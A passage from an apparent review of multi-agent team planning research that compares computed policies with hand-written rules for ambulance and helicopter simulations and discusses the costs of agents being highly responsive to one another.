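The researchers' plans differed most clearly from the computed plan when four civilians were at the first fire and one at the second. All three researchers sent four ambulances to the first fire and one to the second, where the lone ambulance could not rescue the civilian. The computed plan sent three to the first and two to the second. Matching the number of ambulances to the number of civilians fails when one ambulance is too slow to save anybody, even though it seems fair and efficient.

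This advantage depended on an accurate estimate of the probability that civilians' health would deteriorate. When Nair and Tambe understated that probability by 5 per cent or more, the computed plan sent one ambulance per civilian, as the researchers had chosen to do.

The two tests are the strongest applied evidence for the loop, because the scores came from outside the model. The tests cover two fires at a time, three human planners and at most 40 runs per setting, and they concern only the initial assignment of roles. Nair and Tambe could test the helicopter teams only in their own model, because the helicopter simulator was no longer accessible.

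### Can a rule express an optimal policy?

A computed policy may depend on so many details that no short rule reproduces it. This hardly matters for starting teams, because the helicopter assignment consists of four numbers and the ambulance plan needs one line for each possible report.

Strategies such as the watching escort are harder to add to hand-written rules. The loop fills gaps that developers have left open, so if the only open choice is whether to send a message now, it will not produce an instruction to wait and watch. A less restricted search has to find the strategy, and a person has to recognise it and write a new step into the program. The new rule may cover only the common cases. This can be worthwhile if the missing cases add little reward, which the designer can check by evaluating the rule in the same model.

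### Can a small model give good advice?

Taylor and colleagues question whether a high-quality policy is worth the computation when the model is inaccurate, since the team may never receive the expected reward. They favour plans that take less computation and more reasoning during the mission.

Nair and Tambe's results suggest that even a rough model of crash risk can help in choosing a starting team. With a 25 per cent error in one crash rate, the computed team got about 2.6 transports through, compared with 2.0 for the method that ignored crashes. A sensible rule of thumb might have done better than that method.

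Advice about the interpreter is harder to transfer, because even within the cargo mission, the comparison of STEAM with the FC Portugal rule came out differently for a different starting team and reward. Designers can more safely reuse the finding that cost and risk should affect replacement than a threshold taken from one mission.

### Is a responsive teammate always better?

The recommended rules make agents respond to more details, such as the distance left to fly or the place where a scout crashed. This can make the agents harder for their teammates to predict. Durfee and Lesser studied this trade-off in 1988, and Lesser and Corkill summarise the findings.

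In that work, each agent told the others when its situation departed too far from what the team's plan assumed. With a wide tolerance, agents sent fewer messages and the plan changed less, but it fitted the situation less precisely. Responding to every small change took communication, computation and time, so the less responsive team could do better overall. In one case it did better even when the researchers ignored this overhead, because the responsive team kept changing its plan, and agents abandoned work and then had to go back over it.

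Lesser and Corkill describe similar effects elsewhere. In a 1979 study of traffic lights that adjusted to one another, Brooks and Lesser improved performance by limiting how much a light could change at once and how often it updated. Without these limits, each light would respond to neighbours that were about to change. Another group found that deliberately delaying messages could help agents solve a shared constraint problem.

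A globally optimal policy already accounts for part of this. If an agent's flexibility confuses its partner and lowers the team's reward, the optimal policy makes that agent less flexible. The objection applies more strongly to correcting one rule at a time while holding everything else fixed. Each correction may look good on its own, but agents that adapt at the same time can undo one another's work.

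The usual models also leave out the time agents spend thinking and the work they waste when a plan changes. A designer could add a penalty for each change of plan and compute the policy again. If the new policy ignores small changes, the designer may be right to keep a simple rule with a wide tolerance. Lesser and Corkill report that simple coordination strategies work well when agents have very little or very much to do, or when their behaviour varies a great deal. More elaborate strategies are worth using mainly at moderate workloads, when agents are predictable enough for the planning to be useful.
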